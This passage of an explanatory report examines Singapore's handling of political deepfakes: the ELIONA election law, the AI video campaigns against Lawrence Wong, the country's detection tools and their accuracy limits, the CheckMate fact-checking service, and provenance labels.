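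MPs also wanted assurance of impartiality. *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025* (Chelvan and Chan, 2025) mentions that the prime minister appoints the Returning Officer. The prime minister usually leads a party in the same election. Teo said that the same criteria protect every candidate and that officials do not consider whom a fake helps. This limits their discretion, although they still have to judge what is realistic.

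Outside Parliament, the analysts who spoke to Chin in September mostly welcomed the bill but worried about enforcement. Kankanhalli said other countries had found such laws hard to enforce. Benjamin Ang of Nanyang Technological University said experts doubted that a US ban on AI voices in automated calls could stop foreign actors. Soon called the Singapore bill "surgical" because it was specific about the offence and the period, and Teo cited her in Parliament. Soon had some official ties through her post at the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS), a state-funded centre that helps the government detect fakes.

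### The 2025 election

The law took effect in January 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025). Its first ban ran from the issue of the writ on 15 April until polling closed on 3 May.

AI videos appeared almost immediately. The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025) reported that the broadcaster CNA had identified 11 potentially problematic ones, seven of which featured Lawrence Wong. The most widely circulated, with more than 70,000 plays on TikTok, combined an AI-generated portrait of Wong with a computer voice speaking Thai and a caption correctly saying that Parliament had been dissolved. It seems unlikely to have changed many Singapore voters' minds. The Star's *‘Are you single, old man?’* (2025) reported that other videos that month had manipulated visuals of candidates or added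 an AI avatar or voice-over to real footage.

Some of the more deliberate deception came from fake accounts. Marketing-Interactive's *Fake social media accounts target political parties ahead of GE2025* (2025) describes at least 20 on Facebook and Instagram that posted misleading content about political parties. Many used AI-generated pictures to pass as ordinary Singaporeans. ELIONA does not cover images of invented voters, however realistic they are.

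Teo said that July, in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025* (2025), that there had been no surge of malicious synthetic content and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voice-overs. She did not say whether the Returning Officer had issued any takedown orders under the new law, or how many. The penalties may have deterred people, or perhaps nobody was planning a serious fake, and one election is too little evidence to tell which.

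### The code of practice

Teo responded to the complaint that the ban was too short by promising a code under POFMA that would apply all year. It would require the big platforms to be more open about manipulated content, for example by labelling it. Teo said the government intended to issue the code in 2025.

There is no sign that the promised code on deepfakes is in force. POFMA Office's *Codes of Practice* lists three codes, on credible sources, political advertising and the abuse of online accounts. None is about deepfakes. In August 2026 an MP asked about compulsory labels for AI content, and the digital development ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that it was still following technical standards and would assess whether to mandate them. It did not mention the promised code, which would be odd if the code were already in force.

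Platforms got new duties in 2026 under a different law, the Online Criminal Harms Act. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026), which comes under that Act, is meant to disrupt malicious accounts and activities. It may not cover a false video about the prime minister's career, because such a video is not necessarily a crime.

### Fakes outside elections

Such videos began to appear in large numbers in late 2025, a few months after the election. CNA analysed nearly 300 Chinese-language YouTube videos about Singapore and found that seven in ten attacked Wong, with invented stories of infighting and threats to his leadership. South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos* describes computer-generated Mandarin voice-overs and hashtags chosen to fill Chinese-language search results. The videos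 had millions of views, though experts suspected bots could account for them. Malay Mail (2026) reported that YouTube told CNA it had terminated the channels CNA flagged, but new videos soon appeared.

ELIONA did not apply because there was no election. It might not have applied during an election either, because the videos seem mostly to tell false stories about Wong, and the ban covers only fakes of a candidate speaking or acting. Joan Pereira had raised a very similar case in the debate when she asked about AI-generated podcasts on a candidate's past. Teo compared them to coffee-shop gossip, which people tend to discount.

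POFMA has no such limits, but the government chose not to use it. In March 2026, MDDI (2026) explained that anyone living in Singapore could tell the storylines were made up, and that YouTube had removed most of the videos it knew of. Fadli Fawzi, the Workers' Party MP who had asked about this, doubted that public education would be enough. In *Speech by Fadli Fawzi on AI and Media Literacy*, he cited a report that a 20-minute video could cost as little as one or two US dollars to make.

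His colleague Sylvia Lim then asked whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are obviously fake. MDDI (2026) replied in May that it weighs a range of factors, but did not say whether it does any testing. Her question was a good one, because Teo herself had cited a survey in which only one in four people in Singapore could tell deepfakes from real videos. The ministry may still be right, since recognising an absurd story is easier than spotting a fake face, but it has not published any evidence.

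In July 2026 CNA reported on two more campaigns. *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) counted about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia and more than 3 million views. According to *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026), from the Thai outlet Thairath, at least 30 accounts had posted over 550 videos, nearly 90% of them false or misleading, which fits CNA's figure. The accounts reused the same faces, voices and scripts so that many people seemed to be discussing the same thing. One story described a trip, which never took place, in which Singapore's foreign minister begged China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port.

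Experts at Nanyang Technological University told CNA that viewers don't have to believe every story for this to work. Repetition makes the claims familiar, and people gradually come to doubt what the government tells them. If that is right, Teo's comparison with coffee-shop gossip was too optimistic, because gossip rarely comes from 30 apparently separate people using the same script.

The other campaign used the face of a real person, Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) found that the videos mixed praise for Singapore with falsehoods. They had more than a million views. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, discussed why people keep watching videos that they half suspect are fake, saying in NUS Computing's piece of the same title that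 "detection does not equal rejection". The videos are deepfakes in the strict sense, but ELIONA would not cover them even during an election campaign, because Ma will never be a candidate in Singapore.

The government has other powers. Those MDDI (2026) listed in March 2026 include the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, which allows the government to keep hostile information campaigns from viewers in Singapore, and the Broadcasting Act, which allows it to block egregious content. By July the authorities had blocked 14 posts claiming that Indians were overrunning Singapore. *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space* (Hamzah, 2026) reported that the posts relied on selective images and footage of crowded streets and a religious festival. The government was evidently willing to act quickly against content that attacked an ethnic group, whether or not it was a deepfake.

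The platforms are adding their own tools. CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reported in November on a tool that lets politicians and popular accounts find and report AI content that uses their image without consent. It could help Wong if someone fakes his face on TikTok, but, like Meta's facial recognition, it does not help against invented people such as the women in the July videos.

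## Detection software, provenance labels and fact-checkers

Someone who receives a suspicious video can look for visible faults in it or run it through a deepfake detector, software that estimates how likely it is that AI generated or altered a recording. They can also read its provenance label, if it has one, to see who published the file and how it was edited. Or they can ignore the footage and check whether the video's claim is true.

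### Visible faults

In Chia's December 2023 article, Dimitry Fisher of Aicadium advised people to look for distorted movements and for speech that doesn't match the speaker's lips. He also told them to consider the message, because anything that "sounds too good or too bad to be true" is probably fake or heavily edited. If they were still unsure, he advised them to watch the video again closely and do some research.

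Fisher said the visual tips worked for now, and Lu Shijian expected them to become less useful. Two years later, Yang Yinping, the director of CATOS, said people should stop relying on them. According to Koh (2025), in *Free tool to counter deepfake content to launch in 2026*, she said tips about unnatural blinking and blurred mouths might have worked in the past, but even the world's best tools could not consistently detect very realistic deepfakes. Yang was promoting a labelling tool, which gave her a reason to play down the alternatives. But her centre also builds detectors, so her admission is fairly credible.

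The old faults had not disappeared by 2026, though. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* lists three in that year's fake Zoom meeting:

- The speech did not match the speakers' lips.
- All of it came through one Zoom account, whoever seemed to be talking.
- The background was distorted, and the Zoom logo was partly hidden and out of line with the foreground.

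Fisher told people to look for the first of these faults. The police took the faults as evidence that the scammers had laid fake speech over pre-recorded videos. That suggests the officials on screen could not have answered questions. However, the fake Lawrence Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks, which probably made the call feel live.

The police had a big advantage over the victim because they already knew the meeting was a scam and could replay the footage. He was in what looked like a meeting with the president, the prime minister and Canada's foreign minister, and few people in that position would examine the Zoom logo.

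Fisher's advice about the message should stay useful longer than his advice about lips. The police now tell people to check the source, the context and what the sender wants before examining the picture and sound. Singapore officials never ask anyone to transfer money during a call, so such a request reveals a scam however good the video is. Checking for a request doesn't help much with the fake videos of Lee Hsien Loong discussing foreign affairs, because they asked viewers for nothing.

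### Three detectors built in Singapore

Chia's article of 4 September 2024 was about Einstein.AI, ST Engineering's deepfake detector. A client uploads a video, and the software looks for odd eyebrow or lip movements and for audio frequencies that probably came from a computer. It then produces a report with a transcript and summary of the audio, a list of related news found online, and a score for how likely the video is to be a deepfake.

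The company built the tool for businesses such as banks and investment platforms, not as an app for the public, although the reports were supposed to benefit investors and social media users. The transcript and the news list may be more useful than the score. A bank employee who sees that a minister has apparently endorsed a cryptocurrency can check whether any newspaper reported it, without knowing which facial details, such as eyebrows, can reveal a deepfake.

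The police have a different tool, AlchemiX. HTX, the science and technology agency that serves Singapore's police and other home affairs agencies, had it in use by April 2024. Lim (2024) explains in *Fighting the scourge of deepfakes with AlchemiX* that the user uploads an audio or video file and an algorithm checks it for signs of deepfaking. For audio, the user can add a genuine recording of the speaker, and the software measures how similar the two voices are. A poor match is a good reason for suspicion, but a close match is much weaker evidence that the recording is genuine, because voice-cloning software is designed to produce one.

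Investigators and courts also need more than a detection score. At an Interpol conference where HTX presented AlchemiX, HTX forensic examiner Ashley Roshan Colombo said investigators need fast results they can interpret, while forensic examiners need methods they can explain and reproduce.

The Sleuth is detection software from A*STAR, Singapore's main public research agency. A*STAR's *The Sleuth* describes three detection engines, for audio, video and lip-syncing. The software also marks the altered segment, which is useful for a fake like the 2023 video of Wong, where much of the footage was genuine. According to A*STAR Research's *Hidden hazards* (2025), tools of this kind look for small inconsistencies in facial movement, lighting, the timing of sound and picture, and physiological signals (usually things like blinking or a pulse). The Sleuth can also compare written claims with reliable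 online sources, so it is partly a fact-checking tool.

It is now one of the tools of CATOS, which A*STAR hosts. MDDI's *Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) to Receive S$50 Million* (2024) puts the centre's funding at S$50 million over five years, which covers more than deepfakes. MDDI's *Online Trust and Safety Research Programme* lists the centre's original tasks, which included detecting deepfakes, testing watermarks and studying what makes people susceptible to harmful content. The last S$30 million was mainly for detecting hate, discrimination and threats to safety, for further research, and for a virtual space where developers can test their tools.

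A*STAR's *AI for Online Trust and Safety (OTS)* credits CATOS with six new technologies, four of them already in use at organisations including GovTech, the broadcaster Mediacorp and the Public Transport Council. It is unclear how many of the four relate to deepfakes. One CATOS project, CrystalFeel Plus, analyses emotions in text.

### How accurate detectors are

A*STAR, which developed The Sleuth, reports that the tool's engine for detecting manipulated faces was at least 90% accurate on a "blind dataset", which normally means recordings the developers did not use in training. The figure doesn't cover the audio or lip-sync engines. Lim's article on AlchemiX gives no accuracy figure.

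Results like A*STAR's may not hold up on newer fakes. April Chin writes in *Turning Deepfakes Against Themselves* that detectors can be more than 95% accurate on familiar data but that their accuracy can "drop sharply" on new data. She is co-chief executive of Resaro, which sells tests of detectors, so she has a commercial reason to stress the problem. She also doesn't say how large the drop is, but her explanation is plausible. A detector learns the traces that existing generators leave, and new generators, which Chin says appear almost weekly, may leave different ones.

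He Shengfeng, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, said that many existing tools also perform poorly on Asian languages and accents (Loh, *SMU and South Korea to create seminal AI deepfake detection tool*). He and a South Korean team planned to begin work in January 2026 on DeepShield, a detector that can handle Singlish and Korean dialects. They aimed to collect about 200,000 genuine clips and make the fakes themselves, so that they would know what had changed in each. They expected this to take about three years.

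In August 2026, Singapore's water agency, PUB, ran a photo of a crocodile in Pandan Reservoir through several AI-detection tools, but the results were inconclusive (Chesterman, 2026, *Why policing truth is no longer enough*). The authorities suspended water activities for two days and searched for the animal before confirming that the photo was fake (Lim, 2026, *Man, 30, to be charged over fake photo of crocodile sighting*). The man accused of making it worked for PUB's maintenance contractor, and his supervisor had reported the picture (CNA, 2026, *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results*).

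A detector trained on faces and voices might be of little use on a photo of a crocodile. But PUB had several tools and a strong reason to want an answer, and it still had to send people out to look.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector really is 90% accurate, most of the videos it flags can be real. If a platform scanned 100,000 videos, of which 1,000 were fake, a hypothetical detector that was right 90% of the time on both real and fake videos would flag 900 fake videos and 9,900 real ones.

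| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real videos | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 900 of the 1,000 fakes, but it also flags a tenth of the 99,000 real videos. Only 900 of its 10,800 alarms are correct, or about 8%. If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, it would take down 11 genuine videos for every fake.

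The result depends heavily on how common fakes are among the videos checked. If half of the 100,000 videos were fake, the same detector would correctly flag 45,000 fakes and wrongly flag 5,000 real videos, so 90% of the flagged videos would be fake. Detectors are therefore much better suited to checking a video that someone already has reason to doubt than to scanning everything on a platform. The Returning Officer's use of them in elections is closer to the first case, because it normally starts with a complaint.

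A platform could also act only on very high scores. That would cut the number of false alarms, but more fakes would get through.

### CheckMate

A person can often check the claim in a video without working out whether the video is fake. CheckMate, the WhatsApp service in Chia's December 2024 article, takes this approach. It began as a side project of public-sector employees volunteering for better.sg, a group that builds technology for the public good, according to GovInsider's *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)*.

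Its founder, Tan Bing Wen, wanted at least twice as many volunteers, ideally before the 2025 election. He also planned to add generative AI to the WhatsApp chatbot that January to automatically detect signs of a scam or unreliable news. He hoped these changes would make the service faster and more accurate.

In Tan's best example, messages sent days before the presidential election of September 2023 claimed that the candidate Tan Kin Lian had won 60% of the vote. CheckMate's team debunked the claim for users who had sent in screenshots. A deepfake detector would have been useless because the false claim was in the text.

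The project's documentation, better.sg's *checkMate*, describes how the service handles a message. The software first compares it with earlier submissions and, if it matches one the checkers have already assessed, sends the user that answer. If the message is new, human volunteers and AI agents vote on a category, such as scam, satire or legitimate. They also score factual claims for truth. When the votes are clear enough, the user gets a verdict, and AI can write an explanation of it.

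RSIS (2024), an international affairs school at Nanyang Technological University, argued that using many checkers reduces the influence of any one person's bias. This is probably right, but a group can share a mistake. CheckMate counts a volunteer's vote as correct if it agrees with the majority, so someone who is right when most others are wrong gets marked down. CheckMate's documentation covers only text and images. A user with a suspicious video would have to send a screenshot or describe the claim, which may be enough to debunk an investment offer but leaves out the voice and lip movements.

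It is unclear whether Tan's chatbot upgrade arrived on time. According to RSIS, CheckMate was already using generative AI to explain the giveaways in scam messages by June 2024, so the planned upgrade expanded on an existing feature. The published code includes the AI agents that vote, but the documentation is undated. The project was still active in July 2025, when Digital for Life, the national digital skills campaign, published *Take Note When Fact-checking Information Online* (2025) under CheckMate's name. Its advice was to verify the source, compare the claim with trusted sites and be wary of dramatic headlines.

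Fact-checkers also have to work in the language of the content they check. RSIS's *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026) warned that misleading Chinese-language AI videos about Singapore were benefiting from weaker moderation outside English, and recommended monitoring in more languages. CheckMate lets users choose English or Chinese, but this helps only if someone forwards the message, and viewers who already believe a video have little reason to do so.

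CNA Verify investigates disinformation operations, especially those aimed at Singapore. CNA (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary fact-checking. Investigators can show that many accounts are using the same script, which a volunteer checking one forwarded message would probably miss.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where a file came from, so that people have less to check themselves. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a publisher labels a photo, the software records its origin, adds a digital signature and binds both to the file. Each later edit adds another signed entry. If someone secretly changes the photo, the signature should no longer match.

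CATOS built a tool called Provo to make this easy for publishers. According to an undated CATOS user guide, publishers log in with a password sent by email, upload an image or an MP4 video, and paste the resulting code into their website. Readers would be able to inspect the labels with a free browser extension.

Koh reported in November 2025 that Provo would launch in 2026, and Marketing-Interactive expected details of the public release that May. CATOS demonstrated the tool on 12 May at a Singapore conference, where Mediacorp also discussed using labels in its newsroom. But the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reflecting on the Singapore Content Authenticity Summit 2026* (2026) describes Provo as a newsroom tool and does not mention a public launch. It is unclear whether Provo has launched publicly since then.

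Even if Provo is widely available, a missing label does not prove that a video is fake. Most people don't label the videos they take on their phones, and speakers at the conference described adoption across industries as uneven. Labels can also get lost. Marketing-Interactive reports that the information survives when people repost a file, but a screenshot is a new file and normally won't carry the old label. Some websites don't display labels. Adobe's *Chrome browser extension overview* describes a tool that shows them on those sites, but only if they are still attached.

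A missing label would be stronger evidence of a fake if the publisher were known to label everything. If The Straits Times did so, a clip with the paper's logo and no label would deserve suspicion, as the fake doorstop interview with Wong did. Unless publishers label consistently, treating unlabelled videos as fake would make it easy for politicians to dismiss genuine footage.

A valid label doesn't prove that a video is true. It can show who signed the file and what they changed, but a publisher or a scammer can sign a false story, so the viewer still has to know whether to trust the signer. The news standards body IPTC (2026) keeps a list of verified publishers to help with this.

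The government is moving slowly on provenance labels. In May, HTX signed a two-year agreement with Adobe to build a trial system for recording the origin and history of digital media (HTX, 2026). At the conference that month, Jasmin Lau, a junior digital development minister, said labels were important but that Singapore was being conservative about legislation because of the complexities involved.
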